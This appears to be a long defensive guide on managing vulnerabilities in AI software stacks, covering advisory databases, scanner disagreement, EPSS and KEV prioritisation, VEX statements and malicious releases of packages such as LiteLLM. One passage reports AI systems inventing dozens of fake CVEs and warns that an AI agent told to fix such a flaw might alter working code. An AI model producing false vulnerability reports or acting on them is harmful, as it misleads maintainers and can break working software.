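Many AI projects have duplicate vulnerability records. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 597 records about AI frameworks, serving engines and agent software from public databases, company reports and a bug bounty site. Merging duplicates by hand left 251 distinct vulnerabilities in 18 projects, about 2.4 records per vulnerability.

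A scanner merges records automatically by grouping any that list each other as aliases. If the CVE record is an alias of the GitHub record, and the GitHub record is an alias of the Python one, all three belong together. OSV also has a field for related records, which a scanner should not merge. For example, OSV's record for the torch flaw lists a related record from Chainguard, which makes container images.

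The merged records may have different affected ranges. The safest policy is to report a match if any record covers the installed version, and to show the engineer where the ranges differ. This produces some false alarms, but a scanner that kept only one record might keep the OSV list that omits v2.5.1.

Merging separate advisories can also hide a flaw. If a scanner merged vLLM's two advisories about unsafe model loading and kept only the first one's range of affected versions, it would report that vllm 0.7.0 was safe, even though the fix in that release failed.

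The second advisory also shows a limit of matching one package at a time. An affected range can't include a condition about another package, such as whether an older PyTorch is installed, so the advisory lists every vLLM release before 0.8.0.

### Who writes the records

Most scanners combine several of these public databases, and some companies add private ones.

| Database | Who writes the records | What it adds | Main gaps |
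|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List | Software makers, open-source projects, researchers and other numbering organizations | A shared number and a description for each flaw | Often lacks exact package names, and may not name a fixed version |
| NVD | Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | CPE names and some severity scores | Many records now have no CPE |
| GitHub Advisory Database | Maintainers and researchers, with GitHub's staff reviewing many entries | Package names, affected ranges and fixed versions | Covers far fewer flaws than the CVE List |
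| PyPA Advisory Database | Volunteers and automated tools working with the Python Packaging Authority | Records for packages under their PyPI names | Lacks some known Python flaws |
| OSV | Google's software, mostly from other databases' records | One format, with searches by package and version | Can repeat its sources' errors or add new ones |

GitHub's database is much smaller than the CVE List partly because it concentrates on packages. Many CVEs are for products such as routers and phones, which the retailer's Python environments don't contain. GitHub also imports CVE records that its staff haven't reviewed, and these often have no package name to match.

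None of these databases has a simple way to find all AI software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) searched for relevant GitHub advisories using words such as "llm", "langchain" and "vllm". The retailer doesn't have this problem, because its inventory already lists the package names.

The Python database can miss flaws in ordinary Python packages. *PyPitfall* (2025) describes a search of NVD and the CVE List for the phrase "Python library", which found 67 CVEs with enough detail to identify an affected PyPI package. The Python database lacked 26 of them, so a scanner that used only this database would have missed more than a third. The researchers suggested adding the missing CVEs, so the gap may have closed since then.

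### NVD's change in 2026

NIST once aimed to analyze every CVE, adding CPE names, severity scores and other details. It fell behind in early 2024 and never cleared the backlog. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but new ones still arrived faster than they could process them.

On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would prioritize certain CVEs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three groups: flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the US government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. NVD still lists all other CVEs, but NIST doesn't plan to analyze them soon. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into the same category.

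A scanner that searches only NVD's CPE data can miss these CVEs because their records may not contain a product name it can match. The retailer might then get no results for a new vLLM flaw that GitHub and OSV already list under "vllm". The scanner should be more likely to find the flaw in Ray's browser check, since CISA has reported attacks that use it.

NIST also stopped routinely scoring flaws that already have a score from the organization that assigned the CVE number. It will reanalyze a changed record only if it knows the change affects its own data. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis, which NIST will schedule as resources allow.

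This change should matter less for Python packages than for software without a purl. The retailer's GPU driver doesn't come from PyPI, so a scanner is more likely to need a CPE to find the driver's vulnerabilities. The retailer should therefore also follow NVIDIA's security bulletins.

### Rising numbers and invented flaws

The number of CVEs has grown even faster since NIST made its decision. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. The site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In April, Infosecurity Magazine reported a Cisco engineer's forecast of 70,135 for all of 2026.

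Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also shows the increase, with monthly disclosures rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Greig (2026) reported these figures in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Many of these flaws had presumably been in the software for years, so a longer list doesn't mean the software has become worse. But the retailer can get new alerts for packages it hasn't changed, and its engineers have to check those alerts.

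Some of the new records describe flaws that don't exist. In August 2026, JFrog reported that AI had invented 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). Six were supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a small database program that many applications contain. The invented records reached NVD, and one had the maximum severity score of 10.

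If a vulnerability record describes an invented flaw but has a real package name and a plausible version range, a scanner will still report a match. An engineer may then spend hours looking for a flaw that doesn't exist. Constantin warns that AI agents are especially likely to be fooled, and an agent told to fix the flaw might change working code.

An advisory from the project's maintainers, or a code change that fixes the problem, is good evidence that a flaw is real. A flaw without a fix may also be real, because flaws sometimes become public before a fix is available, as in LMCache. When there is no fix, the engineer can ask the maintainers or try to find the faulty code. The CVE Program can reject invented records, so the scanner should update its copy of the data often enough to remove them.

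### How much scanners disagree

Some disagreement between scanners comes from the inventories they make for themselves. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) removed this source of error by giving five tools exact package names and versions, then compared their results with OSV's list of vulnerabilities for those versions. The PyPI part of the test had 250 entries from 76 packages, including the machine-learning library Keras.

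| Tool | OSV's PyPI entries that it found | Its PyPI findings that were in OSV's list |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 95% | 67% |
| Trivy | 94% | 72% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 86% | 40% |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 78% | 53% |
| Dependency-Track | 69% | 66% |

Dependency-Track found every entry in the JavaScript and Java parts of the test but missed 78 of the 250 Python entries. It had done best in Rosso and colleagues' test of identifiers, so good handling of SBOMs doesn't guarantee good results for Python packages. One possible reason is that 19% of the Python entries had no CVE number, the highest share of the four ecosystems. A tool that relies on CVE numbers would have trouble matching those entries.

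The last column is harder to interpret because Mandl and colleagues used OSV as the correct answer. OSV can be incomplete, so some of the extra findings may be real vulnerabilities. They also left out pre-releases, so the test did not include difficult versions such as 2.6.0a0.

Scanners differ even more on whole containers, where they have to find the packages first. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, ran Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner on 52,895 widely used images. Only 2.7% of the distinct vulnerabilities appeared in all three scanners' results, while 66.8% appeared in just one. Trivy caused part of this gap by failing on about a fifth of the images, mostly because several copies were competing for the same cache.

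An earlier comparison, *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025), found no vulnerability that all seven container scanners it tested reported. Trivy and Grype agreed most, with a similarity of 69.4%. This rose to 76% when the researchers counted only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, so different identifiers explain some of the disagreement but probably not most of it. The researchers also ruled out SBOM quality as a cause.

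These container tests cover all kinds of software, including operating-system packages, so their figures may not apply to the retailer's Python packages. But they do suggest that getting fewer alerts after switching scanners is poor evidence of better security. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study that ran nine tools on the same Java and JavaScript application, and the tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies.

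The retailer could give the same SBOM to two scanners that use different databases and investigate any differences in the results. It should repeat the search at least daily to catch new records. It can keep a small test inventory containing torch 2.5.1. If a scanner doesn't report CVE-2025-32434 for that entry, the engineers shouldn't trust its empty results for other components.

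## Deciding which matches matter, and fixing them

The retailer's search found eleven matches in five packages. Some of the upgrades might take weeks, and a couple of the flaws can't affect the assistant at all, so the engineers need to know which matches to deal with first.

### Four claims about a vulnerability

By itself, an alert such as "torch 2.5.1: CVE-2025-32434, critical" shows only that a vulnerable version is present, not that anyone has attacked it. Three further claims each need separate evidence.

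| Claim | Where the evidence comes from | CVE-2025-32434 at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerable version is present | The inventory, compared with advisories | True: training has torch 2.5.1 |
| The application can run the vulnerable code | Reachability analysis, or reading the code | True only if a script sets weights_only=True |
| An attacker can supply the harmful input | Facts about the deployment, such as where files come from | True only of people who can write to the company's model storage |
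| Attackers are using the flaw | KEV and reports of attacks, with EPSS as a forecast | No reported attacks |

An attack on the retailer is possible only if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes, so a reliable "no" to any of them is enough to set a match aside. Attacks on other companies mainly affect how quickly the retailer should act.

The answers go out of date at different speeds. When somebody changes the version of torch, the inventory should change too. But an engineer can open a firewall port or start loading models from a public website in an afternoon, and a scanner may not detect either change.

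### Reachability

Reachability analysis tries to establish whether an application can execute the vulnerable code in a dependency. A typical tool works like this:

1. It finds out which function contains the flaw, from the advisory or from the code change that fixed it.
2. It lists the places where the application starts work, such as the function that receives a customer's message.
3. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, covering the application and its packages.
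4. It looks for a path through the graph from one of the starting places to the vulnerable function.

This works fairly well in languages such as Go, where the source code usually shows which function a line will call. In Python, that often depends on data read while the program is running. vLLM, for example, reads the name of a model's architecture from a configuration file stored with the weights, looks the name up in a table and imports the matching class. A tool that reads only vLLM's source code can't determine which model the retailer will load. If it ignores such calls, it will report the code for every model as unreachable. If it treats them all as possible, it will report a flaw in the Nemotron-VL code as reachable on a server that has never loaded a Nemotron-VL model.

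Python programs can also replace a package's functions while running, or load plugins that the application's source code doesn't mention. A pickle file specifies which functions to call, so reading the source code won't reveal them all.

Compiled code causes a separate problem, because a call graph built from Python code stops where Python calls compiled code. The TorchScript engine involved in CVE-2025-32434 is compiled, so such a graph leaves it out. Some research tools trace calls from Python into compiled code, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did for libraries bundled in wheels, but most scanners probably don't.

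An engineer can instead run the application and record which functions it calls. If the vulnerable function appears in the recording, it is reachable. If it doesn't appear, it may still be reachable, because customers may send messages that the test didn't include.

Even a perfect call graph would flag every script that loads a saved model with torch.load, but CVE-2025-32434 matters only when the call uses `weights_only=True`. Searching the retailer's training scripts for "torch.load" would take a few minutes and give a better answer. For Python, "reachable" is a more trustworthy result than "unreachable", so the engineers shouldn't close an alert just because a tool found no path.

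### Severity scores and forecasts

CVSS describes how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage would follow. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, developed the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to estimate how likely exploitation is. For example, the SANS Internet Storm Center says that a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using is more dangerous in practice than an unexploited 9.8 flaw in obscure software.

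An EPSS score estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. In an example from GitHub (2024), a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means that the vulnerability has about a 91% chance of being exploited in that period, and that 95% of other vulnerabilities are less likely to be exploited. The estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it isn't the chance that someone will use the flaw against the retailer.

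CVE-2025-32434 has a high severity score but a low estimated chance of being exploited soon. Its CVSS score has been 9.3, or critical, since 18 April 2025. Its EPSS estimate, the chance of exploitation within a month, was 0.43% on 6 June 2026, according to GCVE (2025). That was still higher than the estimates for 63% of vulnerabilities, because most have almost no chance of being exploited in a given month. If the chance stayed at 0.43% every month, it would be about 5% over a year.

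Both scores can be right. CVSS assumes that somebody attempts the attack, but an attacker would have to get a malicious file to someone who uses an old PyTorch with the restricted loader on. Many people with an old PyTorch leave that loader off, and an ordinary malicious pickle already works on them. But EPSS may underestimate such flaws, because it is trained on observed attacks. Security companies can detect attacks on web servers from the network, while a malicious model file that runs inside a private training job may leave nothing for them to see.

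EPSS scores can also change abruptly, so a score without a date is hard to interpret. The tracking site CVElogic shows this flaw at 1.22% until 27 May 2026, when its score fell to 0.43% in a single step. The cause was more likely a change in the model or its data than a sudden loss of interest among attackers. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version of EPSS for 15 June and described it as a 23% improvement on the previous one.

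Organizations also disagree about how much priority a severity score warrants. CVElogic reports that Ubuntu gives the PyTorch flaw medium priority, even though NVD scores it 9.8.

### Evidence of attacks

CISA (2026) adds flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog "based on evidence of active exploitation", so a listing is much stronger evidence of attacks than a high EPSS score. A flaw's absence is less informative, because CISA can list a flaw only after an attack happens, somebody notices it and the evidence reaches the agency. OpenCVE, another tracking site, shows CVE-2025-32434 as not in the catalog.

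CISA added the browser flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on 17 August 2026. US federal agencies had until 20 August to patch Ray or stop running it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. CISA did not describe the attacks, and listed their connection to ransomware as unknown. The retailer has no such legal deadline, but its version of Ray, 2.51.0, has the flaw.

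EPSS seems to have given little warning. CraftedSignal's *Active Exploitation of Code Injection Vulnerability in Ray* (2026) reports the listing alongside an EPSS estimate of 0.37%. That number comes from one secondary source, so it is uncertain. If it is correct, attackers were using a flaw that EPSS rated about as unlikely to be attacked as the one in PyTorch. This could happen even if EPSS is accurate, because about four in a thousand flaws with an estimate near 0.4% should be attacked within a month. But a low estimate doesn't justify delaying a fix once there is evidence of attacks.

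AI software now appears in KEV regularly. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers CVE-2026-9198, which lets people without an account run code in Langflow 1.0.0 through 1.10.0. CISA added flaws in Ray and in MLflow, a program for logging training runs, in the same week, according to TWCERT/CC's *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報* (2026). In early September it added flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

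Starlette is a Python library for building web services. The retailer's engineers may never have heard of it, but vLLM's web interface uses FastAPI, which depends on Starlette, so a copy is in the serving environment. They can find its version in the inventory and compare it with the advisory. Ray is also easy to overlook. Field Effect, a security company, points out that teams often install it as a Python package inside a machine-learning environment, so it doesn't look like an ordinary business application. The company recommends checking developers' machines, containers and cloud systems for Ray.

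#### How CISA sets deadlines

The short deadline for Ray came under Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June. CISA wants agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists the directive's four questions:

- Is the vulnerable machine publicly exposed?
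- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

Deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and agencies can leave some flaws unfixed until the next major upgrade or rebuild. CyberScoop reports that when all four answers indicate high risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

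The retailer could use the same questions, with some care. For CVE-2025-32434, CISA judged in April 2025 that an attack could be automated and would give total control, but that nobody was exploiting the flaw. The retailer's training machines aren't publicly exposed, so the flaw would meet two of the four criteria. An engineer's laptop running Ray on localhost isn't publicly exposed either, yet a web page can attack it. The questions also don't cover whether the application runs the vulnerable code. This makes them quick to apply to thousands of machines, but a vLLM server would get the same deadline for the Nemotron-VL flaw no matter which model it served.

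### Recording the decision with VEX

When the engineers decide that a match is harmless, they need to record why, or the scanner will report it again on its next run. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a machine-readable format for this. A VEX statement identifies a vulnerability and a product, and gives one of four statuses.

| VEX status | Name in CycloneDX | When the retailer would use it |
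|---|---|---|
| Not affected | not_affected | The flaw can't be exploited in this product |
| Affected | exploitable | The flaw matters here, and the engineers should say what to do about it |
| Fixed | resolved | This release of the product contains a fix |
| Under investigation | in_triage | Nobody has worked out the answer yet |

A "not affected" statement should come with a reason. CycloneDX lists standard reasons, such as the vulnerable code being absent or unreachable, or an attack needing a dependency the product doesn't have.

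Suppose that the retailer's adapted model, support-assistant-v3, handles only text. This CycloneDX file explains why the Nemotron-VL flaw doesn't matter on its server:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "vulnerabilities": [
    {
      "id": "CVE-2026-116177",
      "analysis": {
        "state": "not_affected",
        "justification": "code_not_reachable",
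        "detail": "The flaw is in vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL models. This server loads only support-assistant-v3, a text-only model from another family.",
        "lastUpdated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
      },
      "affects": [
        { "ref": "urn:cdx:3e0f8a52-6c1d-4b7e-a2f9-8d4410c7be65/1#serving-vllm" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The long reference at the end points to vLLM's entry in the serving inventory, so the statement doesn't cover copies of vLLM elsewhere in the company.

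A scanner that supports VEX can hide a match marked "not affected", so a wrong or outdated statement can hide a real danger. If the retailer later switches to a Nemotron-VL model so that customers can send photos, this statement becomes false. The "detail" field helps because it records the fact the statement depends on.

A "not affected" statement can be true but misleading. An engineer could mark CVE-2025-32434 "not affected" because the retailer's training scripts leave weights_only unset and so never reach the vulnerable code. But the scripts use ordinary pickle instead, and hiding the alert would remove the best prompt to fix that. Marking the CVE "affected", with an instruction to upgrade, would be more useful.

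Suppliers can publish VEX statements too. vLLM's maintainers could say whether a flaw in a dependency matters to vLLM in general. They can't know which model the retailer serves or who can connect to its server, so the retailer still has to make some decisions itself.

### Ranking the retailer's matches

The right order depends on the retailer's setup. Suppose its agent stores message history with LangChain, its engineers write all the prompts, customers can send only plain text, LMCache isn't installed, and model files come only from internal storage.

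| Order | Package and flaws | Main reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ray: CVE-2025-62593 | Attackers are using it, and a web page can trigger it | Upgrade to 2.52.0 or later everywhere, including laptops, and turn on the login |
| 2 | langchain-core: CVE-2025-68664 | Any customer can try it, and the agent holds keys | Upgrade to at least 0.3.85 |
| 3 | torch: CVE-2025-32434, CVE-2026-24747 | Could let an attacker take over training, but needs a bad file in internal storage | Restrict who can write there now, then move to 2.10.0 or later |
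| 4 | vllm: CVE-2026-73557, CVE-2026-73559 | The second can crash the server, but needs access to the API; the first is under investigation | Upgrade in the next planned release |
| 5 | scikit-learn: CVE-2024-5206 | Exposes customers' words only to people who get the model file | Retrain or clean the classifier before sharing it |
| 6 | langchain-core: CVE-2026-34070, CVE-2026-44843 | The agent doesn't accept the input that either attack needs | Include in the next LangChain upgrade |
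| None | vllm: CVE-2026-105756, CVE-2026-116177 | One needs LMCache and the other a Nemotron-VL model | Record as not affected |

The top two flaws, in LangChain and Ray, are close in priority. A customer can attempt the LangChain attack at any time, while the Ray attack requires an engineer to open a malicious web page. But attacks on Ray are confirmed, and we don't know how easily a model's reply can carry harmful data into the fields that the LangChain flaw depends on. Each fix requires upgrading by only a few releases, so the engineers should be able to finish both within a week.

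Ranking torch third is more debatable, because its NVD score of 9.8 is the highest of the eleven. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would need an employee's access or a stolen account. Insiders do misuse their access, as ByteDance's intern did, and the training machine holds years of customer conversations, so the flaw ranks above one that can crash the server. If the engineers planned to try a stranger's checkpoint next week, it would rank first.

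The scikit-learn flaw could also become the top priority. It poses no risk while the classifier stays inside the company, but if a partner is due to receive the classifier file on Friday, the engineers have to clean it before then.

Ranking upgrades is more practical than ranking individual flaws. Moving langchain-core to 0.3.85 fixes the second-place flaw and one of the two in sixth place, so the engineers needn't spend long on whether that sixth-place flaw is exploitable. Fixing the other requires a move to the 1.x series. Upgrading to vLLM 0.30.0 fixes three of the four vLLM flaws, including both harmless ones, and the engineers would need to check whether it also fixes the fourth, CVE-2026-73559.

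### How common vulnerable dependencies are

Researchers can rarely see what companies run, so they study public code. Shuhan Liu and colleagues examined 52 open-source language models for *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, published in August 2025. They read the import statements in each model's repository and found 482 packages, 94 of which come with Python. They then collected 890 vulnerabilities in those packages from the security company Snyk's database.

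Of the 33 repositories with dependency files, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version of a package. (A table elsewhere in the paper counts only 30 such repositories.) The worst case was transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, where 18 of the 22 specified versions or ranges were vulnerable.

The researchers found that 19.8% of pinned exact versions were vulnerable, against 28.5% of version ranges, but this comparison overstates the risk of ranges because they counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it had a flaw. Installing from a range normally gets the newest version it allows, which may be fixed, while pinning a flawed version installs that flaw every time.

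The vulnerabilities were disclosed a median of 56.2 months after the first affected release. An earlier study of the wider Python ecosystem found a median of 39 months. Liu and colleagues suggest that packages used for language models may get less scrutiny. Their data gives only weak support for this, because 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities were in TensorFlow, Django and Ansible. Django, a web framework, and Ansible, a server administration tool, are not typical AI software. The two studies also used data from different years, and later data leaves more time for old flaws to be found.

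Only nine of the 52 projects (17.3%) had accepted a code change related to a vulnerability. The researchers found 100 such changes, 79 of which upgraded a dependency. Half of the upgrades happened within 11 days of the fixed version's release, and the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day figure covers only projects that upgraded. The search relied on words such as "security" and "CVE", so it would have missed an upgrade described as "update transformers".

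The researchers say they did not test whether the models' code could reach the vulnerable functions. They also relied on Snyk for the affected versions and severity ratings. A larger limit for the retailer is that they studied repositories rather than deployments. Developers often publish a model's code and then stop updating it, so the 75.8% figure is weak evidence of how many working AI systems have a vulnerable package.

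In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar studied unsafe models instead of unsafe packages. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for example because their files could run code when loaded. They searched GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 repositories. One popular text classifier appeared in 449 repositories, and developers had made 24 other models from it.

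An analysis of 1,156 Python files found recurring patterns in how developers used the models, but none included a check on where a model came from or any attempt to make it safe. Many developers relied on the loading library's default settings or turned its protections off.

An attacker can exploit flaws in torch.load only if people load files they shouldn't trust, and Nguyen and colleagues show that public code often refers to such files. Their numbers probably overstate the danger somewhat. A scanner can flag a harmless file, and code that names a model may never have run. A model's page may also offer a safetensors copy alongside the pickle, and Hugging Face's library normally loads the safetensors copy when both are available.

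### Why upgrades stall

The retailer's engineers may know exactly which version fixes a flaw and still be unable to install it quickly.

**Exact version requirements.** vLLM is tied to particular versions of torch, so the serving team couldn't install a new PyTorch fix straight away. They would have to wait for a vLLM release built for the fixed version or compile vLLM themselves. Smaller packages have the same problem. For example, each version of torch has a matching release of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, so the two have to be upgraded together. A single unmaintained package with compiled code can keep a whole environment on an old version of torch.

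**GPU software.** Each PyTorch build is for a particular version of CUDA. PyTorch 2.5.1 had a build for CUDA 12.1, but 2.6.0 did not, so a team on CUDA 12.1 had to change its CUDA version to get the fix for CVE-2025-32434. A larger jump, such as from CUDA 12 to 13, also needs a newer driver, which the administrator has to coordinate with every team that uses the machine. Newer builds also eventually drop support for older GPUs, so a team might need new hardware to run patched software.

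**Saved models.** scikit-learn doesn't support loading a model saved by a different version, and warns users who try. The old model may work correctly, give slightly different answers, or fail to load. The safe approach is to retrain it, but the retailer then needs the original tickets and settings, and time to check that the new classifier sorts tickets as well as the old one. Some old PyTorch checkpoints also won't load under the stricter default in 2.6.0 and later until an engineer converts them.

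**Abandoned projects.** TorchServe was once PyTorch's own serving engine. Its maintainers have stopped work on it and warn on the project page that they plan no more security patches. Existing copies keep running, so a company has no obvious reason to replace them. A scanner may also find fewer new flaws in an abandoned project over time because nobody is looking for them or writing advisories. The retailer should record the end of a project as it would a vulnerability, and plan a replacement before it needs one urgently.

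Frequent small upgrades make most of these problems easier to handle. A team that has stayed on torch 2.5.1 since 2024 has to deal with two years of incompatible changes in the week a serious flaw appears. Upgrading every few months leaves only a few changes to deal with at a time, but the team has to test regularly, even in months when no upgrade fixes anything important.

### When there is no fix

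Most flaws have a fix by the time they become public. In the data from Liu and colleagues, maintainers had fixed 68.9% before disclosure and 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days for the latter. The remaining 3.1% had no fix, mostly in less popular projects. While the retailer waits, or if no fix is coming, it can still make an attack harder or less damaging:

- **Turn the feature off.** When JFrog disclosed the flaw in LMCache's separate cache server, users could have gone back to running the cache inside vLLM.
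- **Restrict the input.** An operator who needed the separate server could have made it listen only on localhost. For a flaw in a file loader, the equivalent is to accept files only from storage that few people can write to.
- **Use an older version.** The LMCache flaw first appeared in 0.3.9, so 0.3.8 didn't have it. This is rarely a good option, because old versions tend to have other flaws. In packages with known vulnerabilities, a median of 87.5% of versions had at least one, according to Liu and colleagues.
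- **Patch the code.** An engineer can change the faulty lines in the retailer's own copy. The inventory should record the patch, and somebody has to check after each upgrade whether it is still needed.
- **Limit the damage.** The retailer can run the program under an ordinary account, in a container that has no passwords it doesn't need and can't connect to the internet.
- **Replace the package.** This is the only lasting answer for an abandoned project, and usually the slowest.

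The retailer may also decide to leave the flaw unfixed. Someone should then be responsible for that decision and review it on a set date, since attackers may start using the flaw in the meantime.

### After the upgrade

Installing a fixed package doesn't change a program that is already running, because Python keeps the old code in memory. The engineers have to restart Ray on every machine in the cluster, rebuild any container images that include it, and then scan the environment again. Otherwise, the inventory could list version 2.52.0 while the old version is still handling requests.

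An upgrade also doesn't remove an attacker who got in earlier. In its guidance for the most urgent cases, CISA tells agencies to save evidence before they patch, starting with data in memory, which disappears when a machine shuts down. They should then look for signs of unauthorized access and produce a report within 72 hours after the flaw is added to KEV, according to Inside Privacy.

The retailer has been running a vulnerable copy of Ray for months while attackers were exploiting it elsewhere. Its engineers should check Ray's job history on the laptops and the training machines for commands that none of them submitted. If they find any, they should replace every password and key that those machines could read.

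## Malicious package releases

The flaw in Ray harms the retailer only if somebody exploits it. A malicious release is a package version into which an attacker has put harmful code, and that code may run as soon as an engineer installs or imports the package. When it does, most of the questions used to rank vulnerabilities no longer matter, because the attacker doesn't need to reach the retailer's server and the application doesn't need to call a particular function.

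The usual advice to install the newest version can also be wrong, because the newest release is often the malicious one. A team that hasn't upgraded for months may be safe. PyPI may remove the release within hours, but installing a clean version afterwards doesn't protect passwords that were already stolen, and some malware stays on the machine after the package is gone.

### Attacks on AI packages since 2022

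| Package and harmful versions | Date | Time online | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, the copy on PyPI | December 2022 | Up to five days | Copied files, SSH keys and environment variables |
| ultralytics 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | December 2024 | About 12 hours for the first, one for the second and eight for the third | Mined cryptocurrency |
| litellm 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 2026 | 40 minutes or two and a half hours (accounts differ) | Stole credentials and installed a backdoor |
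| mistralai 2.4.6 | May 2026 | About three hours | Stole credentials |
| guardrails-ai 0.10.1 | May 2026 | Researchers found it within about two hours | Stole credentials and tried to spread |
| litellm 1.107.0 | October 2026 | About an hour and three-quarters on PyPI | Stole credentials and installed a backdoor |

**torchtriton.** PyTorch's developers publish unfinished "nightly" builds on their own package index. In 2022 those builds needed a package called torchtriton from the same index. Somebody uploaded a different package to PyPI under that name, and pip installed that one instead. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. According to PyTorch, the harmful program ran only when someone imported the triton package, which PyTorch didn't do by default. It then sent out data including the contents of up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. Stable releases of PyTorch were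 unaffected. Wiz (2022) notes that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, but the victims had no way to check.

**Ultralytics** makes YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. Attackers tampered with a cache of files that the company's build process reused, so the official build included malware. After the maintainers removed the first two bad versions, the attackers published two more using an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked, as PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains. The malware, a cryptocurrency miner, started when an application created a YOLO model. Some victims had never chosen to install the package. ComfyUI, a program for generating images, warned its users that popular add-ons depended on it.

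In March, malware appeared in the LiteLLM gateway's package on PyPI. LiteLLM's developers checked their code during builds with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had compromised. The maintainers believe this gave the attackers the credentials to publish on PyPI. Version 1.82.8 contained a .pth file, which can hold code and which Python reads whenever it starts. Coopersmith (2026) warned in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, a post to a security mailing list, that any Python program in the same environment could therefore set off the malware.

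LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the malware in version 1.82.7 was only in the gateway's server code, but OSV's Python advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), states that importing any part of the package ran the malware. It is safest to treat every machine that installed either version as compromised.

The accounts also disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the repository and breaks the time down into stages. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time, or roughly 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installs took the newest version.

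Mistral AI and Guardrails AI have both confirmed malicious May 2026 releases of their packages. Mistral AI attributes its release to the Mini Shai-Hulud attack, and Google's open-source security team links the Guardrails AI release to the same attack in OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026). Mini Shai-Hulud was a worm that stole credentials from developers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages, which could infect more developers.

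Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the attack to a developer's device and the earlier compromise of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. The Python package mistralai 2.4.6 ran the malware on import, but only on Linux. The infected JavaScript packages didn't work because they referred to a missing file.

Guardrails AI makes a framework for building AI applications. Gurucul, citing the project's advisory, reports that the attacker stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to obtain the project's publishing credentials. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had left through their systems, but this doesn't show whether users lost data, because stolen data would have gone straight to the attacker.

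An application can use Mistral's models without the mistralai package. LiteLLM was not affected in May because it connects to Mistral's API directly. An AI BOM that names Mistral only as a model provider therefore can't show whether an application included the malicious release.

**LiteLLM in October.** Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe how one forgotten key led to a second compromise:

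1. In May, a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal tool for running agents. The team removed the file but didn't revoke the key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and took a GitHub token that gave an owner's access to all of LiteLLM's repositories.
3. The attacker stole two engineers' tokens and made the release process fetch its code from a malicious repository.
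4. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week.

LiteLLM's official container image had been safe in March. This time the malware also reached the images tagged "latest" and "main-stable", according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach.

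### How databases record malicious releases

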